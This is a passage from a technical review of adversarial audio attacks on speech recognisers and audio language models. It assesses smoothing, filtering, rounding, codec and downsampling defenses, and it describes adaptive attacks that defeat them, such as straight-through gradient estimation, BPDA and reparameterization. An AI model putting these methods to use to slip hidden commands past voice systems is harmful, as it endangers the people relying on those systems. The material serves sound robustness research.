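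Smoothing replaces each sample with the average or the median of a short window around it. Yang and colleagues use K − 1 samples on each side, so their setting K = 4 covers seven samples, or less than half a millisecond. The median discards a spike that averaging would spread over its neighbours. For example, if the seven samples are 2, 3, 5, 100, 6, 7 and 9, the median is 6 and the average is 18.9.

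Filters act on frequencies. A low-pass filter keeps what lies below a cutoff, and a band-pass filter keeps what lies between two cutoffs. A shelf filter turns everything beyond a corner frequency down by a fixed amount, such as 20 dB, without removing it. Real filters don't cut off sharply. The Butterworth low-pass filter, a common choice in this literature, multiplies the amplitude at frequency f by

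|H(f)| = 1 / √(1 + (f / f_c)²ⁿ)

where f_c is the cutoff and the order n sets the steepness. With a cutoff of 4 kHz and an order of 6, a 2 kHz tone passes almost unchanged, a 5 kHz tone keeps about a quarter of its amplitude and an 8 kHz tone keeps less than 2%.

### Filters treat speech and perturbation alike

Low-pass filtering assumes that adversarial perturbations sit at higher frequencies than speech. But average smoothing, ordinary resampling and all of the filters above are linear, which means that

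g(x + δ) = g(x) + g(δ)

The filter acts on the perturbation as if the speech were absent. If δ lies entirely in the passband, the range of frequencies that the filter keeps, then g(δ) is δ apart from a slight delay, and the recogniser receives the filtered speech plus the whole perturbation. A filter also cannot improve the ratio of speech to perturbation at any single frequency, because it multiplies both by the same number. For example, a shelf filter that cuts the treble by 20 dB reduces both to a tenth of their amplitude there.

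A low-pass filter at 4 kHz leaves an attacker about three quarters of a typical recogniser's frequency bands, which are spaced evenly on the mel scale (4 kHz is 2,146 mels and 8 kHz is 2,840). If a perturbation's energy is spread evenly up to 8 kHz, the filter removes half of it, a reduction of only 3 dB.

A non-adaptive attack may fail even if the filter removes only a quarter of the frequency bands, because the attack's optimiser tuned all the frequencies together until they only just produced the target phrase. The filter also muffles the speech, which may change how the network responds to the same perturbation. Neither effect protects against a perturbation that works on filtered speech and stays in the passband.

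The median is not linear, so this argument doesn't apply to it directly. But where the samples rise or fall steadily, the median of the window is the middle sample, xᵢ + δᵢ, so the filter leaves it unchanged. Median smoothing changes the waveform only where it turns or zigzags, so it mostly affects high frequencies and isolated spikes. Results for the two kinds of smoothing are mixed. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) describes a system that perturbs audio CAPTCHAs so that bots cannot transcribe them. Average smoothing did not recover the original words, but median smoothing reduced the WER. In *SirenAttack* (2019), however, a moving average cut the attack's success rate on single spoken commands to 20.6%.

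### Why rounding does not delete small perturbations

Rounding deletes some changes smaller than the step and enlarges others, as it does in an MP3 encoder. Suppose the step is 256 and a perturbation adds 64 to every sample. A sample of 1,000 rounds to 1,024 with or without the perturbation, but a sample of 1,100 rounds to 1,024 without it and 1,280 with it, a change four times as large as the perturbation.

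The rounded value changes only if a midpoint between two multiples of 256 lies between the original sample and the perturbed one. Midpoints are 256 apart, so this happens to about 64/256, or a quarter, of the samples. Those samples jump by 256 and the rest do not move. The average change is

¼ · 256 + ¾ · 0 = 64

On average, rounding preserves the whole perturbation. It also adds an error between −128 and +128, with a root-mean-square of 256/√12, or about 74.

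Whether this rounding error masks the perturbation depends on the perturbation's shape. A recogniser analyses frames of 400 samples, which can separate about 200 frequencies, and the error spreads over all of them. A steady tone with a peak of 64 has all its energy at one frequency, where it is nearly nine times as strong as the error. A noise-like perturbation with samples of about ±64 is slightly weaker than the error at every frequency. A minimised perturbation may well fail if it is noise-like, since Carlini and Wagner found that faint random noise breaks their examples. The defender could get much the same result by adding noise.

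This calculation assumes that the speech itself carries the samples across several steps, which doesn't happen in near-silence. If the background noise in a pause stays within ±50, adding a perturbation of 64 gives at most 114, so every sample rounds to zero and the perturbation disappears. A sample in a pause has to exceed 128 to survive, and it then rounds to 256. This hinders an attacker who needs to insert words into the pauses, but rounding also deletes weak consonants and the fading ends of words.

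Telephone companies avoid that damage with mu-law coding, which spaces the permitted values closely near zero and widely at high levels, so it also changes quiet perturbations very little. Wong tried mu-law, simulating a reduction from 16 to 8 bits, against an attack on tiny.en, the smallest English version of Whisper. The attack puts the same 0.64-second sound in front of any recording, which makes Whisper end its transcript immediately. The sound's samples stay within ±164 in 16-bit units. Plain rounding with a step of 256 would turn each sample into 0 or ±256, but 8-bit mu-law has steps of only about 6 to 13 units at that level. Whisper returned an empty transcript for every attacked recording, with or without mu-law.

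### Songs that carry commands

Attack designers ran some of the earliest tests of these defenses. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) altered songs so that Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser, transcribed a command that listeners didn't notice. They made one version to feed to the recogniser as a file and another to play through a loudspeaker. They added random noise while optimising the second version so that Kaldi would still recognise the command when the song was played in a room.

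They then tried two defenses, both of which detect attacks by comparing the transcripts before and after processing. "Audio turbulence" adds noise. When the noise had about a thirtieth of the audio's power (a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB), the file version almost always failed, but the loudspeaker version still had a very high success rate. "Audio squeezing" lowers the sampling rate. At 70% of the original rate, the file version succeeded 0% of the time and the loudspeaker version 8%, while the recogniser still correctly transcribed 91% of the audio it was meant to understand. If the original rate is 8 kHz, this removes all frequencies above 2.8 kHz.

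The songs played through a loudspeaker resisted noise because their optimisation included noise. It did not include downsampling, which stopped nearly all of them. Downsampling would still be annoying to use as a defense, since about one ordinary command in eleven would no longer be recognised correctly and would probably set off the alarm.

Yang and colleagues obtained 25 of the adversarial songs and processed them before recognition. Kaldi recognised the hidden commands in all 25 unprocessed songs, in two after downsampling, and in one after either median smoothing or rounding with a step of 256. A difference of one song is too small to show that one method is better than another. When Yang and colleagues counted any change in the transcript as a detection, rounding detected all 25 songs.

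### Single words

The same team tested the genetic algorithm attack that Rajaratnam and colleagues used, again on a classifier of single spoken commands. Without processing, the attack produced the chosen wrong word 84% of the time. Downsampling to 8 kHz reduced this to 3.2%, median smoothing to 2.7% and rounding with a step of 256 to 2.1%. Rounding lowered accuracy on ordinary commands only from 89.2% to 89.0%.

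This is the paper's best result for simple processing, but the attack was easy to defend against. Yang and colleagues limited the perturbation to 5 units per sample, far below the rounding step of 256. By the calculation above, the perturbation then changes the rounded value of at most 2% of samples. The rounding error was about 15 times as large as the perturbation, but still too small to disrupt the classifier.

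Even so, only 63.8% of the adversarial clips got their original label back, compared with 89% accuracy on ordinary clips after the same rounding. About a third of the adversarial clips were labeled as some other wrong word. The result may not extend to other versions of the same attack. Rajaratnam and colleagues' band-pass filter missed most of the genetic algorithm's examples, although their perturbations may have differed in size.

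### Whole sentences

Recovering full sentences was harder. Yang and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 50 recordings from LibriSpeech and 50 from Common Voice, with "this is an adversarial example" as the target. They summarised the results as two effectiveness ratios. With C for the recogniser, y for the correct transcript and D for the error rate, the ratios are

R_benign = D(C(g(x)), y) / D(C(x), y)

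R_adv = D(C(g(x + δ)), y) / D(C(x + δ), y)

Two scores measure the factor by which processing multiplies the error rate, the first on ordinary speech and the second on attacked speech. The first should stay near 1, and the second should be as small as possible. Rounding with a step of 256 scored 1.13 and 0.28 on LibriSpeech, and 1.56 and 0.74 on Common Voice.

Ratios can mislead when the starting points differ this much. Downsampling has an R_benign of 3.87 on LibriSpeech, which looks disastrous, but it means an increase in WER from 3.05% to 11.8%, or about 9 percentage points. Rounding on Common Voice has a milder-looking 1.56 and adds over 15 points. The word error rates themselves are more useful:

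| Processing | LibriSpeech, no attack | LibriSpeech, attacked | Common Voice, no attack | Common Voice, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.05% | 102.8% | 27.5% | 95.9% |
| Median, seven samples | 3.6% | 35.1% | 27.0% | 73.6% |
| Downsampling to 8 kHz | 11.8% | 41.2% | 31.2% | 69.6% |
| Rounding, q = 128 | 3.2% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 75.9% |
| Rounding, q = 256 | 3.5% | 29.1% | 42.9% | 70.7% |
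| Rounding, q = 512 | 12.0% | 25.1% | 52.4% | 68.5% |
| Rounding, q = 1,024 | 30.7% | 36.6% | 62.4% | 70.0% |

On LibriSpeech, the best setting lowered the WER under attack to 25.1%, about eight times the rate for clean, unprocessed speech. On Common Voice, no setting lowered it below 68%. As with MP3 and AMR in ADAGIO, the processing disrupted the target phrase much more than it restored the speaker's words.

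Part of the recovery came from DeepSpeech's optional language model rather than from the processing. The model favours likely sequences of words and so corrects some misheard letters. On attacked LibriSpeech recordings rounded with a step of 256, the WER was 29.1% with the language model and 48.6% without it. After median smoothing, it was 35.1% with the model and 57.9% without it.

Yang and colleagues suggest that single commands were easier to defend because a command classifier relies on local features, whereas transcribing a sentence depends on how the sound changes over time. The size of the perturbations seems a simpler explanation. The genetic algorithm limits perturbations to 5 units, but Carlini and Wagner's attack has no such fixed limit. Its perturbations in these experiments had a mean relative loudness of about −36 dB, which corresponds to a peak of about 127 units in a recording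 that peaks at 8,000. This is about 25 times the genetic algorithm's limit and comparable in size to the error from rounding.

### The price of stronger processing

In the rounding rows, the WER gap between attacked and ordinary speech shrinks as the rounding step grows. On LibriSpeech, it falls from 46.5 points at a step of 128 to 25.6, 13.1 and finally 5.9 points at a step of 1,024. On Common Voice, it falls from 41.5 to 7.6 points. At the largest step, the attack makes little difference, but mainly because the rounding itself causes most of the errors. The WER on attacked speech is lowest at a step of 512 and rises again at 1,024.

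Coarse quantization reduces recognition accuracy because it rounds quiet samples to zero. With a step of 1,024, every sample between −512 and +512 becomes zero. In a recording that peaks at 8,000, this erases any stretch of sound more than 24 dB below the peak, including many consonants. Accuracy falls at smaller steps on Common Voice than on LibriSpeech, probably because some volunteers recorded themselves quietly, so the same step is larger relative to their speech. A defender could scale each recording to a standard volume first, but this would amplify any perturbation along with the speech.

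The sensible setting therefore depends on the recordings and on how common attacks are. On LibriSpeech, a quantization step of 256 raises WER by about half a point on ordinary speech and lowers it by about 74 points on attacked speech, so it reduces average WER if more than about one recording in 160 is adversarial. On Common Voice, the same step reduces average WER only if more than about 38% of recordings are adversarial. Median smoothing is the better choice there, because it lowers WER by 22 points on attacked speech without raising it on ordinary speech.

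Low-pass filtering has a similar drawback. Rajaratnam and colleagues cite an earlier test in which it recovered the original label for 90.11% of Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples, more than MP3 or AAC did, but noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary speech.

All these recovery figures come from attacks computed without the processing. When Yang and colleagues included rounding, downsampling or median smoothing in the attack, it succeeded at least 90% of the time.

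### Perturbations that survive without planning for it

An attacker doesn't always need to include the processing when creating a perturbation. In *PhantomSound*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked speech services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM using only the transcripts that the services returned. Their method inserts sounds resembling phonemes, the basic units of speech, into a spoken command and adjusts them over hundreds or thousands of queries. They made 1,190 adversarial clips from 20 ordinary ones, then processed the adversarial clips in six ways without making new perturbations for each.

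Rounding with steps of 256, 512 and 1,024 affected only IBM's service, where the attack's success rate fell to 73%, 61% and 47%. A sixth-order Butterworth filter with a cutoff of 4 kHz made almost no difference to any service. Downsampling from 16 to 8 kHz reduced the success rate from 100% to 92.4% for Microsoft, 87.5% for Amazon, 71.4% for IBM and 63.3% for Google. With downsampling to 4 kHz, the IBM and Amazon services resisted about 60% of the attacks, and Google's did not accept audio at that rate.

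The difference between filtering and downsampling is odd, because both remove most of the sound above 4 kHz. If the attack needed those frequencies, filtering should also have weakened it. Google rejected audio sampled at 4 kHz, which suggests that Guo and colleagues sent the clips at the lower rate without interpolating them back to 16 kHz. A service may process such audio differently or use another model for it, in which case the perturbation was not tuned for the recogniser that transcribed it. The filter's gradual slope may also account for some of the difference.

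These perturbations had two advantages over those in Yang and colleagues' experiments. They resembled speech, so they mostly occupied the frequencies a speech filter has to keep, and they were fairly loud. In a listening test with 20 volunteers, most could hear the perturbations at close range, although fewer than half thought they sounded abnormal.

Attacks built through queries can still fail when the audio is resampled. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng et al., 2021) describes one such attack, Occam. Its examples stopped working after downsampling to 12 kHz and upsampling back to 16 kHz, which removes only the frequencies above 6 kHz. NI-Occam, a related attack that makes no queries, still succeeded 30% of the time.

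Perturbations designed to work on many recognisers survive this kind of processing better. In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024), Fang, Wang and colleagues optimised perturbations on four different models in turn, then tested them on services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI without querying those services beforehand. All ten target commands worked on all four services. The average success rate was still at least 97.5% after smoothing over as many as seven samples, and at least 95% after downsampling to between 10 and 14 kHz. A command counted as a success if any one of its adversarial examples worked, which is a generous measure. But a perturbation that works on several unrelated models cannot depend on the fine details of one, which are what mild processing tends to disturb.

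How well a defense works also depends on the margin by which the attack succeeds. *Who is Real Bob?* (2019), a study of speaker recognition (identifying who is talking), compares adversarial voices that barely cross the system's decision threshold with "high-confidence" ones that clear it by a margin. Median smoothing was ineffective against the high-confidence voices.

The attack in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these advantages. It computes untargeted perturbations that push the internal representations of several speech models away from their normal values. On English speech, it raised the WER of VibeVoice-ASR, a recent open recogniser not used in the optimisation, to 103.9%. Resampling reduced the WER only to 55.8%, a band-pass filter to 71.1% and quantization to 73.4%. The attack can change each sample by up to 8/255 of full scale,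 or about 1,000 units, which is four times a rounding step of 256. Listeners rated the audio quality at 3.0 out of 5, so the perturbation was not hidden.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same tests on speech with ordinary random noise, which helps separate the effect of the attack from that of the processing. The WER on noisy speech was 3.9% without processing, 5.3% after resampling, 3.0% after quantization and 20.3% after the band-pass filter. Much of the error that remained on adversarial audio after resampling and quantization therefore came from the attack. The filter, whose centre frequency was chosen at random, greatly increased the error rate by itself.

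### Low-pass filters in front of Whisper

Two studies of Whisper test the passband argument more directly. Wong placed a fifth-order Butterworth filter in front of tiny.en and varied the cutoff, using the same muting sound as in the mu-law test. Without a filter, all attacked recordings gave an empty transcript. A 7 kHz cutoff reduced the share of empty transcripts to 35%. The WER on ordinary speech stayed at about 56%, so the model transcribed poorly even without the filter.

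With lower cutoffs, the share of empty transcripts rose to 55.5% at 6 kHz and 68.5% at 5.5 kHz, then fell to 55% at 5 kHz. At 7.5 kHz the filter had no effect. This pattern suggests that the filter did not work only by removing frequencies the attack needed, because lower cutoffs should then have worked at least as well. Butterworth filters also shift the timing of frequencies below the cutoff, which may have disturbed the sound in ways that depend on the exact setting. Wong notes that most results came from a single run, so some of the pattern may be chance.

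*Beyond Waveform Robustness* compares several attacks on the larger Whisper-small, all computed without the filter. The low-pass filter raised the WER on ordinary LibriSpeech recordings from 4.75% to 6.45%. It almost completely stopped a muting attack of the kind that Wong used, reducing the WER from 99.5% to 7.5%. For a standard gradient attack, the WER fell from 61.1% to 16.3%. Two attacks designed to transfer between models lost only about half their effect, with the WER falling from 77.7% to 39.2% for one and from 78.8% to 42.0% for the other.

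The paper's own attack generates new audio instead of adding a signal to the recording. It changes a speech model's internal description of the recording, then uses a vocoder, a network that turns such descriptions into sound. The optimiser also penalises energy above 6 kHz, which keeps most of the changes in the frequency range of speech. Filtering lowered the WER under this attack only from 75.4% to 68.4%.

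## Attacking through the transformation with exact or approximate gradients

An adaptive attacker looks for a small δ such that the recogniser transcribes g(x + δ) as the target phrase t. In Carlini and Wagner's formulation, only the loss term changes:

minimise |δ|₂² + c · ℓ(g(x + δ), t), subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

An attacker who also has to evade a detector adds ℓ(x + δ, t) to this objective. In an untargeted attack, the attacker instead maximises the loss on g(x + δ) with respect to the correct transcript.

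Gradient descent needs to know how the loss responds to each sample of δ. The chain rule splits this into two factors:

∇ ℓ(g(x + δ), t) = Jᵀ · v

The vector v is the gradient of the loss with respect to the audio that reaches the recogniser, and a white-box attacker computes it in the usual way. J is the Jacobian of the transformation, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the change in output sample i per unit change in input sample j. The difficulty of the attack depends mostly on J.

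### Where ordinary gradient descent is enough

For a moving average over seven samples, the entries of J are 1/7 inside each window and 0 elsewhere. The gradient for an input sample is therefore a seventh of the sum of v over the seven outputs that the sample contributes to. Linear filters and resampling also compute weighted sums, with weights that don't depend on the audio. The attacker can implement any of these transformations as a layer in front of the recogniser, let standard deep-learning software compute the derivatives, and leave the rest of the attack unchanged.

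An exact gradient also concentrates the perturbation where it can still affect the loss. If a filter removes everything above 4 kHz, changes to δ there have no effect on the loss, so the gradient is zero at those frequencies and the optimiser doesn't make δ louder by adding to them.

For rounding, J is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the midpoints between steps, where the output jumps. The loss therefore contributes nothing to the gradient, whatever v is. Only the energy term is left, and it shrinks δ towards silence.

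Codecs have the same problem, because the decoded audio depends only on the encoded bits, and a small enough change in the input almost always leaves every bit the same. The encoder is also usually a separate compiled program, so deep-learning software can't differentiate it.

### Gradient masking

A defense with no useful gradients can look very strong in tests because the standard attacks depend on gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image defenses accepted that year by the machine-learning conference ICLR and found that seven relied on this effect, a kind of gradient masking. Attacks designed to get around it broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

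Defenses can make gradients less useful to an attacker in several ways. Rounding and compression produce what are known as shattered gradients, which are missing or incorrect because the operation has no useful derivative. Defenses that transform the input at random give the attacker a different gradient each time. Defenses that apply a network many times in succession can produce gradients too large or too small to use.

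Gradient masking blocks only one way of searching for a perturbation, but some researchers presented missing gradients as an advantage of compression. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues argued in *Compression to the Rescue*, an abstract for a demonstration in August 2018, that compression is usually non-differentiable and so "denies a useful gradient to the attacker". They applied this reasoning to JPEG, MP3 and AMR.

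### Approximating the gradient

Athalye and colleagues' answer to shattered gradients is the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker chooses a smooth function h that behaves roughly like g, and then works as follows:

1. Run the real transformation on the current audio to get y = g(x + δ).
2. Feed y to the recogniser and compute the loss ℓ(y, t) and its gradient v with respect to y.
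3. Multiply v by the transposed Jacobian of h instead of that of g.
4. Move δ a small step in the direction that this result gives for lowering the loss, and keep it within the loudness limit.
5. Repeat until the real g(x + δ) produces the target phrase.

The simplest stand-in is the identity function, h(x) = x. Its Jacobian leaves v unchanged, so the attacker skips the third step and applies v directly to δ. This is the straight-through estimator. It is a natural choice because a defender needs g(x) ≈ x on ordinary speech, since much larger changes would risk ruining the transcripts.

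The method takes very little code. Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, attack audio language models through the Opus codec and write the straight-through estimator in one line:

C(x) = stop_grad(Opus(x) − x) + x

When the software computes C(x), the two copies of x cancel and leave the real output of Opus. The stop_grad function makes the software treat the bracket as a constant when it computes gradients, so only the final x contributes, with a derivative of 1.

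The attacker has to run the real transformation in the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both passes was either many times less effective or completely ineffective. If the stand-in is the identity, for example, using it in both passes removes the transformation from the calculation and leaves the original non-adaptive attack.

Athalye and colleagues used the straight-through estimator to get past JPEG compression and reduced colour depth, the image counterparts of MP3 and rounding. For other defenses, such as thermometer encoding, they used a closer approximation of the transformation. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of zeros and ones that records which of a series of thresholds it exceeds. An attack that the defense's designers built for this encoding left the classifier 50% accurate. Athalye and colleagues replaced each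 jump from zero to one with a ramp on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0% at the same perturbation limit.

### Why a wrong gradient still helps

Suppose a recording is a single sample with value 1,000, and the defender rounds it to the nearest multiple of 256. The attacker wants the recogniser to receive 1,280, so the loss is (y − 1,280)², where y is the rounded value.

The sample rounds to 1,024. The true derivative of the loss with respect to the sample is zero, so ordinary gradient descent never moves it. The straight-through estimator uses the slope of the loss at y = 1,024, which is 2 · (1,024 − 1,280) = −512. With a step size of 0.1, the sample rises by 51.2, from 1,000 to 1,051.2. This still rounds to 1,024, so the second step is the same size and takes the sample to 1,102.4. The third step takes it to 1,153.6, past the midpoint at 1,152, and the rounded value becomes 1,280.

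The slope of −512 was wrong at every step, but it had the right sign. The first two steps left the recogniser's input unchanged. They still contributed to the attack, because the attacker stores the unrounded sample and the small changes add up.

A real clip has tens of thousands of samples, and the gradient doesn't have to be right for each of them. Suppose the attacker changes the audio by −αv, where α is the step size. After rounding, the change is −αv + e, where e is the error that rounding introduces into the move. To a first approximation, the loss changes by

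vᵀ(−αv + e) = −α|v|² + vᵀe

The first term always lowers the loss. The second can raise or lower it, because some samples stay where they are while others jump by a whole step. Unless the speech is close to silence, rounding preserves a shift on average, so these errors largely cancel. For example, if 64,000 samples each move by 10 units and the rounding step is 256, about 4% of them jump. If the errors are independent, the random part of the total movement is only about 2% of the intended part.

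Carlini and Wagner likewise explain that in their attack on MP3, single steps are probably incorrect, but the errors average out over many steps. This is also why BPDA often takes more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

### When the approximation fails

The cancellation breaks down when the errors in e consistently oppose the attacker's moves. Even a plain delay can cause this. At a 16 kHz sampling rate, one cycle of a 1 kHz tone lasts 16 samples. If the transformation delays the audio by eight samples and the attacker doesn't correct for it, each peak of the tone in v lines up with a trough in the input, and the identity gradient points in exactly the wrong direction at that frequency. A delay is easy to undo, but a transformation that rebuilds speech can shift each frequency by a different amount. g(x) may then sound the same as x but differ greatly from it sample by sample.

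Even when the identity gradient isn't wrong, it can make the perturbation louder without helping the attack. If a codec discards the high frequencies, v may still have high-frequency components, because the recogniser would respond to those frequencies if they reached it. The straight-through estimator then keeps adding high-frequency energy to δ, which the codec removes. Some of the extra loudness in a BPDA attack may therefore come from the identity approximation, and a better approximation might avoid it.

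Encoders also make decisions that affect many samples at once, so a change in one part of a block can alter the rounding of the rest, particularly when the whole block shares a fixed number of bits. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) reports that the identity gradient defeated MP3 and AAC at a variable bit rate but not at a constant one. Neural codecs replace short stretches of sound with entries from a learned codebook. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) found that the identity gradient made little progress against them and that a smoother substitute did much better.

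Sometimes a better gradient cannot help the attack. In a silent pause, for instance, rounding removes any perturbation limited to less than half the rounding step, whatever method the attacker uses.

A failed attack doesn't by itself show which of these situations the attacker is in. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of gradient masking, including that attacks that don't use gradients do better than attacks that do, and that a much higher limit on the perturbation doesn't produce more successes.

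An attack that still fails with no limit on the perturbation is the clearest sign that the search has missed solutions that exist. For speech, they must exist because an unlimited perturbation could turn the recording into someone plainly speaking the target phrase, which a usable system has to transcribe correctly. Hussain and colleagues came close to this case with linear predictive coding, a model of the vocal tract, when a straight-through attack failed even with perturbations louder than the recording.

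### MP3-resistant examples

In the paper that introduced their attack, Carlini and Wagner used the straight-through estimator to make recordings that DeepSpeech transcribed as the target phrase even after MP3 compression. This required perturbations about 15 dB louder. Their earlier perturbations averaged −31 dB relative to the recording, so these would average about −16 dB, with a peak about 16% of the recording's instead of 2.8%.

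Carlini and Wagner describe their MP3 result in one short paragraph, without giving the bit rate, encoder, number of recordings or success rate. The missing bit rate matters most, because MP3 compression can change audio very slightly or severely depending on the rate. Their result shows that MP3-resistant adversarial examples exist, but it can't be used to estimate how often an attacker would succeed against a particular MP3 setting.

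The public code for Carlini and Wagner's attack shows the procedure in more detail, although according to its documentation it is not the version they used in the paper. At every step, the program writes the current audio to a file, compresses it to MP3, decodes it and computes the gradient from the decoded samples. Every ten steps, it checks whether the compressed version is transcribed as the target phrase. If so, it lowers the limit on the perturbation's peak by at least 20%, or about 2 dB. The code doesn't set a bit rate either, so the encoder uses its default.

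The 15 dB is also hard to attribute to MP3 specifically. In the same part of the paper, Carlini and Wagner report that resisting faint random noise took about 10 dB more distortion. Much of the extra distortion needed to survive MP3 may therefore be needed to survive any small disturbance, with only the remaining 5 dB or so due to the codec's specific effects. They don't describe the two experiments in enough detail to settle this.

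### The claim that adaptive attacks are impractical

Later in 2018, Das and colleagues took the opposite view of adaptive attacks in *ADAGIO*. They tested only non-adaptive attacks because an adaptive one "is prohibitively slow and often does not converge". The September conference version repeats the sentence unchanged. Neither version reports an adaptive experiment or mentions Carlini and Wagner's result on MP3, although both cite their paper for the attack.

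The first half of the claim is doubtful. In *Compression to the Rescue*, Das and colleagues recommend these codecs partly because they have very fast implementations, which an adaptive attacker can also use. If compressing and decoding a short clip takes a tenth of a second, doing so at each of 5,000 steps adds about eight minutes to an attack that already took about an hour. The attacker may need more steps than usual, but can prepare the recording in advance. Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack from one second to ten doesn't make a defense more robust.

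The second half, about convergence, is more plausible. Carlini and Wagner don't say how many of their attempts failed, so most may have. More recently, Roh and colleagues found that optimising only through Opus was unstable and slow. They instead ignored the codec for the first 300 of 1,000 steps, which produced a perturbation that worked on uncompressed audio, and then alternated between steps with and without the codec. Even so, their successful perturbations were changes to a neural codec's internal representation of the sound. Ordinary waveform perturbations, hardened against Opus in the same way, did much worse.

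Later results count against the claim for MP3, though. Prescott and colleagues ran an untargeted attack on the base version of Whisper through MP3 at 8 kilobits per second, a very severe setting. They used the identity gradient, averaged it over eight slightly noisy copies of the audio at each step, and stopped after only 100 steps. They scaled every recording to the same peak, so their limits convert directly into relative loudness.

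At a limit of −40 dB, the attack through MP3 raised Whisper's WER to 104.7%, compared with 82.1% for an ordinary attack without a codec. At −46 dB, the WER was 59.2% with MP3 and 76.8% without it. Compression at this rate causes errors by itself, but that explains only a small part of the errors under the attack through MP3, since the WER after MP3 was 19.6% under a non-adaptive attack at −60 dB. An attacker who only wants to cause errors can evidently optimise through MP3 in a modest number of steps.

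An exact target phrase is harder to produce, and AMR is a different codec. The results on constant-bit-rate compression in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* make it plausible that a straight-through attack on AMR often fails. But Das and colleagues would have had to try one to know whether the codec removes something the perturbation depends on or only spoils the gradient.

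Researchers had raised the same objection when defending an image classifier by resizing and padding pictures at random. They dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible" and wrote that it "may not even converge". Athalye and colleagues then ran an attack that averaged over the random choices. It succeeded on every targeted attempt and reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

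### Downsampling, smoothing and rounding under adaptive attack

Yang and colleagues document their adaptive attacks on simple transformations much better. They modified Carlini and Wagner's attack to account for each transformation in turn, again using 50 recordings from each of LibriSpeech and Common Voice.

The attack on downsampling from 16 to 8 kHz optimised only the samples that are kept. This process is differentiable, so the gradient was exact. Average smoothing is also differentiable, and the attack passed the gradient straight through it.

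For a window containing 2, 3, 5, 100, 6, 7 and 9, a median filter outputs 6. Raising the 6 to 6.5 raises the output to 6.5, while small changes to the other six samples have no effect. Yang and colleagues therefore sent the whole gradient for each output back to the sample that supplied the median. Backpropagation through max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in a window, works the same way. This gradient is also exact, except where two samples tie.

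Rounding has no useful gradient, so they changed what the optimiser searches over. They wrote the perturbation as qδ, where q is the rounding step, and solved

minimise |qδ|₂² + c · ℓ(x + qδ, t)

If every entry of δ is a whole number, the perturbation consists of multiples of 256 and rounding leaves it intact. For example, a sample of 1,000 rounds to 1,024, and a sample of 1,000 + 512 rounds to 1,024 + 512. Athalye and colleagues call this kind of approach reparameterization, in which the attacker searches only among signals that the transformation preserves. The formula works only if δ stays whole; otherwise, multiplying by q just changes the units. Yang and colleagues don't explain how they kept δ whole during gradient descent.

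| Transformation | Success, LibriSpeech | Success, Common Voice | Relative loudness, LibriSpeech | Relative loudness, Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (non-adaptive attack) | – | – | −36.06 dB | −35.65 dB |
| Downsampling to 8 kHz | 92% | 90% | −21.42 dB | −20.91 dB |
| Median, seven samples | 98% | 96% | −23.58 dB | −23.42 dB |
| Average, seven samples | not reported | not reported | −25.64 dB | −25.12 dB |
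| Rounding, q = 256 | 98% | 100% | −11.02 dB | −9.48 dB |

With 50 recordings per collection, 98% means one failure and 90% means five, so the differences between the transformations are small. Yang and colleagues give no separate success rate for average smoothing but report that the adaptive attack made all the smoothing defenses ineffective. They also write that every example for downsampling worked, but their own results list 92% and 90%.

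Attacks defeated downsampling and both kinds of smoothing by differentiating through them directly. They did not need BPDA, because these transformations never masked the gradient. The transformations had looked effective in the non-adaptive tests only because the attacks there did not include them in the optimisation. Even the attack on rounding used a change of variables instead of an approximate gradient.

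On LibriSpeech, the perturbations had to be louder by 10.4 dB for average smoothing, 12.5 dB for median smoothing and 14.6 dB for downsampling, which multiplies the peak amplitude by about 3.3, 4.2 and 5.4, respectively. These figures are upper limits on the increase an attacker needs, since a longer or better-tuned search might find quieter perturbations. The gradients were exact, so a poor approximation can't explain the increase.

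The reason is less clear, since a linear filter such as the moving average doesn't improve the ratio of speech to perturbation at any frequency. Muffled speech may be harder to attack, and a seven-sample average completely blocks a few frequencies, the lowest at about 2.3 kHz. Yang and colleagues don't test whether either effect explains the extra 10 dB.

Attacking through rounding required a far larger increase in the perturbation's level, about 25 dB on LibriSpeech and 26 dB on Common Voice, which makes its peak roughly 18 and 20 times higher. Yang and colleagues describe the increase as small enough for human ears to ignore, but the averages for rounding on both collections are louder than the −15 to −45 dB range they take as tolerable. In a recording that peaks at 8,000, a perturbation at −11 dB peaks at about 2,250, or nearly nine rounding steps.

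Some of this loudness probably comes from the method, which can only change a sample by multiples of 256. In the one-sample example, a change of just over 152 was enough to move the rounded value by a full step, and a sample closer to a midpoint would need even less. An attack with the straight-through estimator can make these smaller changes, so 25 dB probably overstates how much protection rounding gives.

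## Random transformations and attacks that average over them

Each of Yang and colleagues' adaptive attacks targeted one fixed setting, such as downsampling to exactly 8 kHz. A defender can instead choose the setting at random for each recording, for example a low-pass cut-off between 3 and 6 kHz, or one of several sampling rates or MP3 bit rates. Even an attacker who knows the whole scheme then can't know which setting the next recording will get.

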